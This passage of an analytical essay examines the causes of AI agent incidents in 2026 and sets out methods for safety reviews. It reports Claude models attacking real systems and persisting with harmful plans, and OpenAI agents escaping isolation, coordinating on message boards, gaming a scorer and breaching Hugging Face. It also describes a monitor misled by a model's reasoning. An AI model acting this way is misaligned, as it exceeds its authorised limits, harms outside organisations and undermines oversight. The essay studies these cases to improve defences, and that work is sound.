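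Anthropic still stands by the operational explanation and believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. If so, the open connection was necessary for each incident, but other causes could have been necessary too. In a fourth incident, which Anthropic found in August, an early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own task impossible and tried to end the test. The command for giving up did not work because of a second configuration mistake. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run, and it also broke into an outsider's system. A working command would probably have prevented that intrusion too.

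### Rerunning a transcript with different evidence

To find out why the models acted as they did, Anthropic cut each transcript at chosen points, edited the evidence it contained, and let the model continue from there many times. It then counted how often the harmful action followed. This resembles ablation, except that the engineers change what the model has read instead of removing a component.

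If Mythos 5 published the code because it believed the internet was simulated, evidence against that belief should have stopped it. Anthropic tested this by rerunning the model from the point where it was about to commit to its plan. With the original evidence, the model wrote that the internet might be real in about 11 per cent of reruns. Stronger signs of a real network raised this to 88 per cent, but the model went ahead in about 45 per cent of reruns with either set of evidence. An explicit statement that the system was on the public internet stopped the original plan every time, although in 22 per cent of reruns the model then looked for a simulated way to carry it out.

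The same method produced a different result for Opus 4.7, which had known its target was real and assumed it had permission to attack. Further evidence that the company was real barely changed how often the model acted against it, from 69 per cent of reruns to 67 per cent. A notice that access was forbidden cut the figure to 23 per cent, and an explicit ban from the operator cut it to zero.

Anthropic also reran the same transcript with different models. At the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, it held back on the next turn in only about 23 per cent of reruns, while Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 held back every time. That step therefore depended on the model as well as the open connection.

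The reruns undermined the hopeful sign from July. When Anthropic restarted the internal model from the moment it had recognised a real company, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of reruns. If the chance were the same and independent for each block of ten actions, the model would have stopped within a hundred actions about 43 per cent of the time. Anthropic does not know whether the chances are independent, and if they are not, the model might have continued indefinitely.

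These experiments can show whether a piece of text changed what the model did next, given everything that came before it, but not what the model believed or where its tendencies came from. The earlier transcript also contains the model's own harmful steps, which may make it more likely to continue. A reminder of the exercise's limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90 per cent of reruns when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40 per cent when it came three turns earlier. In longer reruns, another Claude model imitated the outside systems, perhaps imperfectly.

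Anthropic's evidence of bias includes a test in which separate copies of Mythos 5 saw each result from the incident in isolation. The copies judged 79 per cent of the results to come from real systems, whereas the model had clearly said so for only about 1 per cent in the original run. But Anthropic asked the copies directly, and they had not read the instructions, which wrongly ruled out internet access. Trust in those instructions, rather than bias, could account for some of the gap. It can't easily explain why the model's answers changed during the run, because the instructions stayed the same. Soon after Mythos 5 committed to its plan, it acknowledged a possible effect on real systems in up to 88 per cent of its answers. About 180 actions later, the figure was around 15 per cent.

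Anyone who reads a model's reasoning can easily accept its mistaken description of its situation. One of Anthropic's AI monitors flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions when it had access to the model's reasoning, which repeatedly described the internet as simulated. The monitor flagged about 50 per cent when Anthropic removed the reasoning.

### Looking for the source in training

Anthropic also searched the models' training for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause. The share of Mythos 5's training episodes containing mild versions fell from 3.4 per cent early in reinforcement learning to 2.0 per cent late in it. If training had directly rewarded this reasoning, the share should have risen.

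Anthropic learned more by comparing two ways of training the model. Before release, it had trained one version of Mythos 5 with tasks that rewarded it for accepting a legitimate obstacle, and another without them. It released the version without the tasks, which employees found much more usable. For the investigation, Anthropic started from a copy saved midway through training, whose average score for biased reasoning was 5.2 on a scale from 1 to 10. Training that copy with more of these tasks lowered the score to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic now thinks that leaving the tasks out was a mistake and probably contributed to Mythos 5's behaviour.

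This experiment explains why the habit persisted better than it explains how it began, since the copy already had the habit before the two paths separated. It also measured behaviour in simulated tests, and Anthropic did not report whether the version trained with more of the tasks would have published the code in the original situation.

### OpenAI's six factors

OpenAI attributed its own incident to several causes from the start. In July 2026, during a security test called ExploitGym, its agents got past controls meant to isolate them. They communicated with one another, reached the internet, and broke into OpenAI's own research systems and parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists four patterns in the models' behaviour and two failures by the company.

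| Factor | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Complex forms of cheating became more common during a training run behind the main model |
| Persistence on impossible tasks | No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed |
| Unauthorised communication | Agents that should have worked alone shared their discoveries on a message board |
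| Goals adopted from other agents | Some agents overcame their own doubts when another agent told them to proceed |
| Missing safeguards | OpenAI ran the test without the instructions, filters and monitors it uses elsewhere |
| Early signs not escalated | One team saw unauthorised messages and internet access in late May |

OpenAI did not report removing these factors one at a time. Doing so would now be hard with the main model, an internal prototype, because the company stopped using it and restricted access to it on 25 July. But the technical report published with OpenAI's summary describes something close to an ablation. After an outage in early July, OpenAI blocked the weaknesses it had found and rebuilt the affected service, which also cleared the message board. It resumed security tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another weakness and built another message board.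 The later attack therefore didn't depend on the first weakness or the first message board, although it did require some route to the internet.

Communication between the agents was probably necessary for this attack, but it isn't necessary for intrusions in general, since each of Anthropic's models worked alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that OpenAI's agents reached milestones together that they could not have reached separately. The three investigators, from METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research, estimated that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 joined the attack, so access to the board was not enough to make an agent take part. Some agents read about the attack and refused to join it.

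An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up on the message board as one that some model had solved. But agents also joined the message board more often when OpenAI let them reason for longer, and an agent with no solution has more cause to use the extra time. Tasks that some model had solved made up 7 per cent of those discussed. OpenAI would have to run the test without the 198 unsolved tasks to learn whether the attack depended on them.

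Anthropic studied a similar question by building a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, with an impossible task and a message board where other agents had left instructions. In these conditions, none of eight ordinary Claude models carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to hack rewards did so in 38 per cent of runs. The result makes reward hacking a plausible cause of OpenAI's incident, but OpenAI's models may differ in other ways, including how long they persist.

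OpenAI estimates that the instructions and surrounding software from its products can make agents over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in this test. It also believes that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. But when a security tool raised an alarm on 27 June, the staff on call traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board in an ExploitGym run, and advised that there was no need to stop the run. Preventing the breach may therefore have required both better monitoring and a stronger response to alerts.

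### Where investigators stop

Each of these factors has its own causes, so investigators need a reason to stop looking further back. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, wrote in *Human error and the problem of causality in analysis of accidents* (1990) that they usually stop when the evidence runs out, when they reach something abnormal that is familiar enough to count as an explanation, or when they reach something they know how to fix. Investigators using the five whys method instead stop after about five steps. A misconfigured connection is a familiar kind of fault that engineers know how to fix, so it was a natural place for Anthropic to stop after a one-week investigation. Biased reasoning is a less familiar explanation and it is less clear how to fix it, and nobody could have tested for it without rerunning the models.

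The causes investigators name also depend on what they look for. In *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (2009), Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel compared eight accident investigation manuals. They found that every manual assumed a model of how accidents happen, and argued that the causes an investigation finds reflect that model. OpenAI's technical report illustrates this. Under lessons for security, it attributes the incident to unexpected coordination, unknown software vulnerabilities and indirect network paths. Under lessons for alignment, it names impossible tasks, persistence and messages between models. Only coordination between agents appears in both lists.

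Outsiders have emphasized other causes. In *OpenAI Model Attacks Hugging Face*, a commentary for a policy institute, Küsters argues that the real source of risk is the freedom people give a model to act, not the model itself. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) warn that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. These views can both be true, but they draw attention to different problems.

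Investigators also disagree about what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI named looking up solutions online as a primary driver of the attack. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the automated scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had a general way to produce the expected answers, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI described this belief too, but gave it less prominence. The difference affects the remedy, because hiding the answers on Hugging Face would have done little to stop agents who could already produce them.

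Hindsight makes early signs look clearer than they were. The test asked agents to attack software, so some suspicious activity was expected, and the alarm of 27 June was a less obvious reason to stop than it now seems. Readers can't fairly judge the decision not to stop without knowing how many similar alarms had turned out to be harmless, and OpenAI did not publish that number. Hindsight also weakens OpenAI's estimate that monitors would have caught the attack, because the estimate concerns the monitors OpenAI runs now, after studying the incident, and not necessarily those it could have switched on in July.

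Liability gives a company another reason to choose its words carefully, because an admitted failure can become evidence in a dispute. OpenAI brought in outside lawyers and had some of its technical experts work for them, which can help keep findings confidential. There is no public evidence that this changed the causes OpenAI named. But its technical report says that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while its public summary, published the same day, says that they "should have", which concedes that the company did something wrong.

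OpenAI also limited the outside investigators to events from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the earlier incidents in training and the later attack on its own systems. It excluded its handling of the incident too. Wijk and colleagues therefore had little opportunity to find a cause in the warnings from May or in the company's response. OpenAI could redact unpublished information, but the investigators said that nothing important to their conclusions was missing except where they noted it. They also acknowledged that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders, and that this had affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, but they stood by their findings.

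### Matching causes to evidence

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan's *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* offers a way to see such gaps. Its framework divides causes into weaknesses in the agent's design (system factors), conditions around the agent (contextual factors) and the agent's own errors (cognitive factors). It then identifies the information an investigator needs for each type. The table applies the framework to Mythos 5's publication of malicious code.

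| Type of factor | In the Mythos 5 incident | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| System | Training without tasks that reward stopping; product safeguards switched off | Documentation of training and safeguards, and access to the model |
| Contextual | An open connection; a false statement that there was none; no stated limits on targets | Instructions, tool settings and network records |
| Cognitive | Dismissing signs of the real internet; persisting with a harmful plan | A full log of the model's actions and reasoning |

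Investigators can disagree in good faith because they have different evidence. An investigator with only the network records would find the open connection. One who also had the transcript would see the model repeatedly describe the internet as simulated, and might conclude, as Anthropic did in July, that a false belief explained the attack. Only someone who could rerun the model would discover that weakening the belief barely changed its actions.

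The framework does not show which factors were necessary. It can also list one problem twice, as the overlapping labels in incident databases can. For example, a model's reckless decision is a cognitive factor, and the training that made the model reckless is a system factor.

### Causes that a second investigator can confirm

Where investigators stop tracing causes affects which causes they mention, but not whether a factor made a difference. Two teams that rerun Mythos 5 from the same point and add the same reminder should find that the model stops at roughly the same rate, even if they disagree about the root cause. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could build on its analysis, and gave METR wide access for a separate investigation of its incidents. Testing what training contributed requires more than a transcript. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR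 urges independent root-cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that outside researchers be able to run the models involved, search their training data and, in the most thorough investigations, remove parts of the data to measure the effect.

Investigators can test only the factors they think to change, so a cause they confirm may be one of several. An independent test can reveal a factor that the first investigators treated as fixed. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran its own security tests of Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. A configuration mistake was therefore necessary for Anthropic's four incidents, but this kind of harm can happen without one. Internet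 access alone was not enough to cause it, since the model took no such actions in the other 34 runs.

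## What each pattern requires of a safety review

A safety review is the set of checks that a system or change must pass before release, and the decision based on them. Investigators start with a failure and look for its causes, but reviewers don't yet know whether anything will go wrong, or whether one error or several would cause it, so they need methods for all six patterns. A method that works well for one pattern can miss another completely.

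### Single faults

The usual defence against a single fault is to have someone read each change and to run tests that can block it. Reading takes little effort and works best when a change, such as a new crisis-line number, has a narrow, predictable effect. Tests can catch effects that nobody predicted, but only if they measure the right harm and a bad result stops the release.

Engineers use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to look for faults before they happen. They list each component, the ways it could fail, and how each failure would affect the whole system. Many teams score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores. In the pharmacy, a wrong entry in the dose table might score 9, 3 and 8, for a total of 216. Slow replies might score 2, 7 and 2, for a total of 28, so the engineers would start with the table.

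Multiplying the scores can be misleading, because a fatal failure that is rare and easy to detect could score 10 × 1 × 2 = 20 and rank below slow replies. The engineers consider one failure at a time, so the work grows only in proportion to the number of components, but they can easily miss combinations of failures. For example, they would probably give the pharmacy's disabled filter a low score, because it harms nobody while the table is correct.

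### Conjunctions and interactions

Analysts who use a fault tree start from the harm instead, writing "a parent receives a wrong dose" at the top and working down to the events that could cause it. An AND gate joins events that must all happen, and an OR gate joins events any one of which is enough. Suppose 2 per cent of new tables contain a wrong entry, the filter is off 10 per cent of the time, and the tests miss 20 per cent of wrong entries. Multiplying these gives 0.0004, or one harmful upload in 2,500. If a reviewer knows the filter is off, the figure rises to one in 250.

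This calculation assumes the three events are independent, and the tree contains only events the analyst thought of. Fault trees also deal mainly with failures, so they are a poor fit for an interaction, in which every change works as intended. Leveson (2026) argues in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that such tools rest on assumptions about accidents that are no longer complete.

Leveson's alternative is Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats accidents as failures of control. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) sets out its four steps: define the losses and hazards, draw a model of what controls what, identify control actions that would be unsafe, and work out how they could lead to a loss. For the medical chatbot whose 150-word limit cut off the warnings that another team had moved to the end, the loss is a patient harmed for lack of a warning,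 and the control action is ending the reply. An analyst who asks when ending a reply would be unsafe has a good chance of answering "before the warning", and can then find the clash between the two changes without assuming that either is broken.

The evidence for STPA is encouraging but limited. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) reports that in every comparison STPA found all the scenarios that older methods had found, and many more. An outside review by Teikari for VTT, a Finnish research centre, agrees that in some systems it has caught faults that older methods missed. Google's reliability engineers have adopted Leveson's approach, according to their article for USENIX, a computing association. In *Mapping a Better Future with STPA* (2025), Klein, one of those engineers, credits it with finding critical design flaws and saving months of rework. But finding more scenarios does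 not necessarily mean fewer accidents, and much of the praise comes from people who developed or adopted the method. STPA also takes a lot of skilled work, and *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes its cost, rather than its value, as the main obstacle to wider use.

Testing the finished release takes less work than testing combinations of changes separately, and it can catch harmful combinations that nobody thought of. If five changes go out together, one test of the whole release covers all 10 pairs. It will reveal a harmful pair if the test measures the harm and no other change hides it. Finding out which changes caused the harm takes more work, because five changes make 2⁵ = 32 combinations.

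| Design for five changes | Versions to test | What reviewers learn | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole release | 1 | Whether it fails | Which changes are responsible |
| Leave-one-out ablation | 6 | Which changes are necessary for the failure | Changes that can substitute for one another |
| Half of the combinations | 16 | The effect of each change and each pair | Effects that need three or more changes |
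| Every combination | 32 | The effect of every group of changes | Causes outside the five changes |

The design with 16 versions is a fractional factorial design, in which engineers test a carefully chosen subset of the combinations. They could test every version that contains one, three or all five of the changes, which makes 5 + 10 + 1 = 16. Each change is present in eight of these versions and absent from the other eight, so engineers can compare the averages of the two groups. Because an AI system's answers vary from run to run, this comparison is less likely to mislead than a comparison of only two versions. The drawback is that the effect of three changes together can look like the effect of a pair. That risk is reasonable if most failures need only one or two conditions, as NIST's researchers found in ordinary software.

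How much work a design takes also depends on the kind of change being tested. Engineers can test 16 sets of instructions with one model, but 16 combinations of training changes require 16 training runs. For training changes, it is usually more practical to test the whole release and look for the responsible changes only if it fails.

### Accumulation

Reviewers usually compare a new version with the one before it. Suppose each of ten releases makes an assistant 1 per cent worse, and the company blocks any release that is more than 2 per cent worse than the last. All ten pass, but 0.99¹⁰ is about 0.904, so the assistant has become almost 10 per cent worse. If reviewers had compared each release with the original version, the company would have blocked the third under the same limit, because it was almost 3 per cent worse.

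A fixed baseline also makes the loss easier to detect. Suppose the original version answers 90 per cent of questions correctly and the reviewers test each version on 1,000 new questions. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so a drop of one point could easily be due to chance. After ten releases the drop is 8.6 points, more than five times the standard error.

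In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated rules for approving updates to diagnostic software. They measured sensitivity, the share of sick patients the software identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. In one simulation, each update worsened one measure by 2.5 percentage points and improved the other by 1.25, and the next update did the reverse. Every two updates therefore lowered both measures by 1.25 points. A rule that allowed a loss of up to 5 points from the last approved version let both measures decline steadily, which drug researchers call "bio-creep". Comparing each update with every version approved so far kept the decline under control.

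In another simulation, the proposed updates improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. The rule that used only the original as its baseline did about as badly as approving everything, because once the software had improved, an update could undo most of the gains and still beat the original. On average, the software in this simulation performed best under the looser comparison with the last version, not under the strict rule.

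To compare a new version with all earlier ones, a company must keep the earlier versions running, or at least keep their results on the same test. The test can also go out of date. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) warns that such guarantees against bio-creep hold only while the data come from an unchanging population. Comparison with any baseline also can't detect a decline in a quality that nobody measures.

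### Cascades

The best place to stop a cascade is between steps, before the next component uses a bad result. Paul and Nandy added such checks to their test system. One checked that the documents the search tool found had an average similarity to the user's question above 0.62. In the incident where a company rebuilt its document index with the wrong model, average similarity dropped from 0.78 to 0.41. A similar check would probably have raised an alarm immediately instead of after nine days. In the experiment, the checks caught 73 per cent of silent degradation and added a median of 120 milliseconds to each request, but Paul and Nandy tested only one system.

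The benefit can be larger for agents, whose tasks have many steps. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time. Without checks, it completes about 37 per cent of 100-step tasks. If a check after every 25 steps detects any error, and the agent may redo those steps once, it gets each block of 25 steps right within two attempts about 95 per cent of the time and completes about 82 per cent of tasks. If the check detects only 73 per cent of errors, the agent completes about 67 per cent.

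The agent also needs an acceptable way to stop when a check fails or a task is impossible. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to confirm that every task has a solution, because agents given an impossible task often look for other ways to finish it. OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that reward a model for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This can make a model less useful, as Anthropic's employees found when they compared versions of Mythos 5.

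Checks between steps can miss an early mistake if everything after it is consistent with it. The agent that misread 3 May as 5 March made bookings that all matched, so a check has to compare them with the user's original request, not just with one another.

### Overlaps

Overlapping faults are hard to separate after release, so reviewers have to prepare for them beforehand. If a company gives two changes to all its users on the same day, engineers can't tell from complaints which change caused which problem. If it gives each change to a separately chosen random tenth of users, 9 per cent get only the first change, 9 per cent get only the second, and 1 per cent get both. Engineers can then measure each change's effect and, with enough users, see whether the two make each other worse.

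A staggered rollout helps only if engineers can tell which users received which changes. Anthropic's changes to Claude Code reached users on different schedules and still looked like one broad decline. A log should record what actually ran, not just what engineers intended to run. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) describes an experiment on AI safeguards in which a different model version from the one requested handled 50 of 112 batches. For 36 of those batches, only the model name recorded with each request revealed the switch.

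Staggering five changes so that each gets a week alone takes five weeks, which is too long to wait for an urgent security repair. Small trials also miss rare faults. A fault that affects one session in 10,000 has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a trial of 1,000 sessions.

### Common causes

Companies often use several safeguards in sequence. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that AI developers need to do this, because no single safety technique is dependable enough. If three checks each miss 10 per cent of dangerous outputs and fail independently, only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent, of those outputs get past all three.

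Reliability engineers use the beta-factor model to allow for shared weaknesses. In this model, β is the fraction of each check's misses that all the checks share. If each check misses a proportion p, the proportion that gets past three checks is

βp + ((1 − β)p)³

With p = 0.1 and β = 0.1, this is 0.01 + 0.09³, about 1.1 per cent. Checks that share a tenth of their misses let through about eleven times as many dangerous outputs as three independent checks would. Once checks share a weakness, removing it usually does more good than adding another check. A fourth check with the same weakness would lower the combined miss rate only from 1.07 to 1.01 per cent, while halving β would lower it to 0.59 per cent.

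In the 1980s some engineers hoped to make software safer by having several teams write the same program separately and using the majority answer. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They ran each version on a million test cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program. Six versions never failed, and even the worst was right 99 per cent of the time.

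More than one version failed on 1,255 of the tests, ten times the roughly 126 expected if the versions had failed independently. On two of those tests, eight versions failed together. About half of the faults occurred in more than one version. For example, more than one programmer checked whether three points lay on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot about 180 degrees. The students had not copied one another, and all the shared faults in the preliminary analysis involved versions from both universities.

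The experiment covered one small program, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. It shows that engineers cannot assume failures are independent, but not that voting is useless. After supporters of the method criticised the study, Knight and Leveson stressed in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had tested only the assumption of independence.

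AI models seem to share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time on one leaderboard, compared with 33 per cent by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study of AI-written programs in which a vote among five models gave less than half the improvement expected if their errors were independent. Copies of one model are even more alike. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents based on the same model were worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters.

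Yang's experiment tested whether this happens with safeguards, using 560 actions that an AI agent should not take. One safeguard was a set of 174 rules that looked for patterns in the text of the action. The others were language models acting as judges. The rules missed 13.4 per cent of the actions and one judge missed 10.5 per cent. Only 1.3 per cent got past both, close to the 1.4 per cent expected if their misses were independent. But when two judges each missed 10.5 per cent, 5.2 per cent got past both, almost five times the expected 1.1 per cent.

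The safeguard that worked best on its own was therefore not always the best one to add to others. When Yang counted only an outright block as a catch, adding the rules to each possible panel of three judges caught 86 more actions in total, while adding the fourth judge caught 22. An extra set of rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's own misses from 13.9 to 11.1 per cent, but every panel of judges already caught the actions that these rules added. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) describes a similar pattern in commercial AI. When one company's model improved, most of the benefit went to people whom other companies' models already classified correctly.

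Safeguards can also fail together without sharing a flaw. Suppose half of all cases are hard, and two checks catch every easy case but each independently misses 20 per cent of the hard ones. Each check misses 10 per cent of all cases, and both miss the same 2 per cent, twice the 1 per cent predicted by multiplying their overall miss rates. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that conclusions about excess agreement can change drastically with assumptions like these. Yang attributes between 32 and 62 per cent of the judges' shared failures to difficulty, depending on the method. The company has the same number of dangerous outputs whatever the cause, but if the cause is hard cases, replacing one judge with another may not help.

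Reviewers can measure shared misses by giving every check the same dangerous cases and counting those that get past all of them. This takes many cases and works best for weak checks. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) notes that correlations become uninformative when a safeguard almost never fails. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, reach a similar conclusion about software that must almost never fail. Good results on a fixed set of cases also do not guarantee protection against an attacker. Yang's rules missed 53 per cent of the harmful actions in one unfamiliar set, and someone who knew the rules could write actions to avoid them.

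### What the laboratories changed

OpenAI and Anthropic have both changed their reviews after failures. Their reforms address different patterns, and the evidence that they work is thin.

| Reform | Main pattern addressed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2025: bad behaviour can block a launch | Single fault, interaction or accumulation | No results when announced |
| Anthropic, April 2026: test each line of instructions | Single fault or conjunction | Found one harmful line after release |
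| Anthropic, April 2026: trial periods and gradual rollouts | Overlap | No results when announced |
| Anthropic, spring 2026: repair of training environments | Common cause | A training experiment |
| Both, August 2026: several barriers around risky tests | Single fault | Attempts to break the barriers, but no comparison of incident rates |
| OpenAI, August 2026: wider monitoring and a rule for pausing | Cascade | Replays of one incident |

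After GPT-4o became sycophantic, OpenAI promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even when users seemed to like the new model. It also began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. A test of the finished model can detect flattery whether one change caused it or several did. OpenAI announced these reforms a week after the release, too early to have results. Later models still reached users with a growing tendency to mention goblins, which suggests that gradual changes in style could get through the review, although this one was far less serious than the sycophancy.

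Anthropic's reforms of April 2026 included running a broad set of tests on each model whenever Claude Code's instructions change, and continuing to remove lines from those instructions to measure their effect. Removing lines had already identified the harmful length limit, which is some reason to trust the method, but it can miss lines that duplicate one another's effects. Anthropic also promised "soak periods", or longer trials before full release, for changes that might reduce the model's intelligence. A longer trial alone would probably not have caught the length limit, which engineers found only with a broader set of tests.

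Anthropic also wants more of its staff to use exactly the same version of Claude Code as the public. That should help catch many faults, but perhaps not one like the caching bug, which Anthropic missed even when it tested public versions.

After the intrusions of 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied largely on one barrier, the configuration of the test environment. It now wants evaluators to verify this barrier before every test, state the permitted targets, and monitor the model as it works. They should phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims about the environment that may be false. In Anthropic's own tests, a classifier blocks suspected escapes, ends the task, and alerts a person. A single configuration mistake should no longer be enough to expose outside systems, unless the other barriers share a weakness.

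OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a similar aim, to stop any single compromise from giving a model unauthorised access to the internet or other internal networks. OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which now uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing as the models it monitors. Staff who receive a top-priority alert must pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule addresses the company's earlier failure to act on warnings, which better detection alone would not fix. But OpenAI's replays of the attack tested only its monitors, not whether staff would have stopped the run.

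The best evidence concerns Anthropic's training environments. In April 2026 the company froze changes to them for about a month and flagged over 10 per cent for problems such as reward hacks and impossible tasks. It later trained a model on 80 environments with known opportunities for cheating. This model behaved worse than ordinary ones in simulations like that of the Hugging Face attack. The experiment supports treating flawed environments as a common cause of several kinds of misbehaviour. It doesn't show how much misbehaviour the clean-up prevented, because Anthropic deliberately chose flawed environments for the experiment. Anthropic suspects that flaws it failed to remove contributed to its own incidents.

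### The costs of finding too many causes or too few

A long list of causes can leave nobody responsible. If a company names six factors, the manager in charge of each can truthfully say that that factor alone would not have caused the failure. Managers may also respond by adding a procedure for every factor. Suppose a company adds ten checks, and each wrongly flags 2 per cent of sound releases. If the false alarms are independent, about 18 per cent of sound releases will trigger at least one false alarm. Staff may then dismiss alarms without looking closely. At Anthropic, new training environments arrived faster than the company could vet them, and human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the automated warnings.

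Naming one cause makes it easier to assign the repair but can end an inquiry too soon. If Anthropic had stopped investigating after finding the open internet connection, it would have left in place a model that also did harm when testers deliberately gave it internet access.

The two dangers call for different remedies, and a company can use both. It can investigate widely and still give each confirmed factor one named owner, a deadline and a test of whether the repair worked. The owner also has to remain in place. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that the safety framework OpenAI was rewriting had belonged to a team the company dissolved in July.

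Reviewers can limit procedure by measuring what each check adds, as Yang did, and removing any that catch nothing the others miss. A check for a rare disaster may go years without catching anything, so reviewers should be careful about removing it. Planting a few dangerous cases tests such a check better than looking at its past record.

### A procedure for an unknown pattern

A reviewer who doesn't know which pattern to expect can begin with the tests that cover the most patterns for the least work.

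1. List the harms that would block the release and make sure that a test measures each one. List every change since the last release, including changes to settings and safeguards.
2. Test the complete release against the last version, a fixed baseline and the best earlier version. If it looks acceptable beside the last version but clearly worse than an older one, suspect accumulation.
3. If the release fails, sort the failures by symptom, date and group of users. If they form separate groups, suspect overlap and investigate each group on its own.
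4. Remove one change at a time. If removing a change stops the failure, add that change alone to the old version. If the failure returns, the change is a single fault. If it doesn't, look for the rest of a conjunction.
5. If no single removal stops the failure, see whether any of them reduces it, then remove changes in pairs or use a fractional design.
6. If the system works in steps, correct the earliest suspicious step and rerun the rest many times. If the later errors become rarer, add a check after that step.
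7. Even if the release passes, give all the safeguards the same dangerous cases. If more get past every safeguard than multiplication predicts, look for a shared weakness or an especially hard kind of case.
8. Release to a small group first, record which version each user receives, and name someone who can stop the rollout.

A reviewer with time for only one test should compare the complete release with a fixed baseline. This can reveal a single fault, a conjunction or an accumulation even if the reviewer doesn't know which to look for, but only if the test measures the harm.
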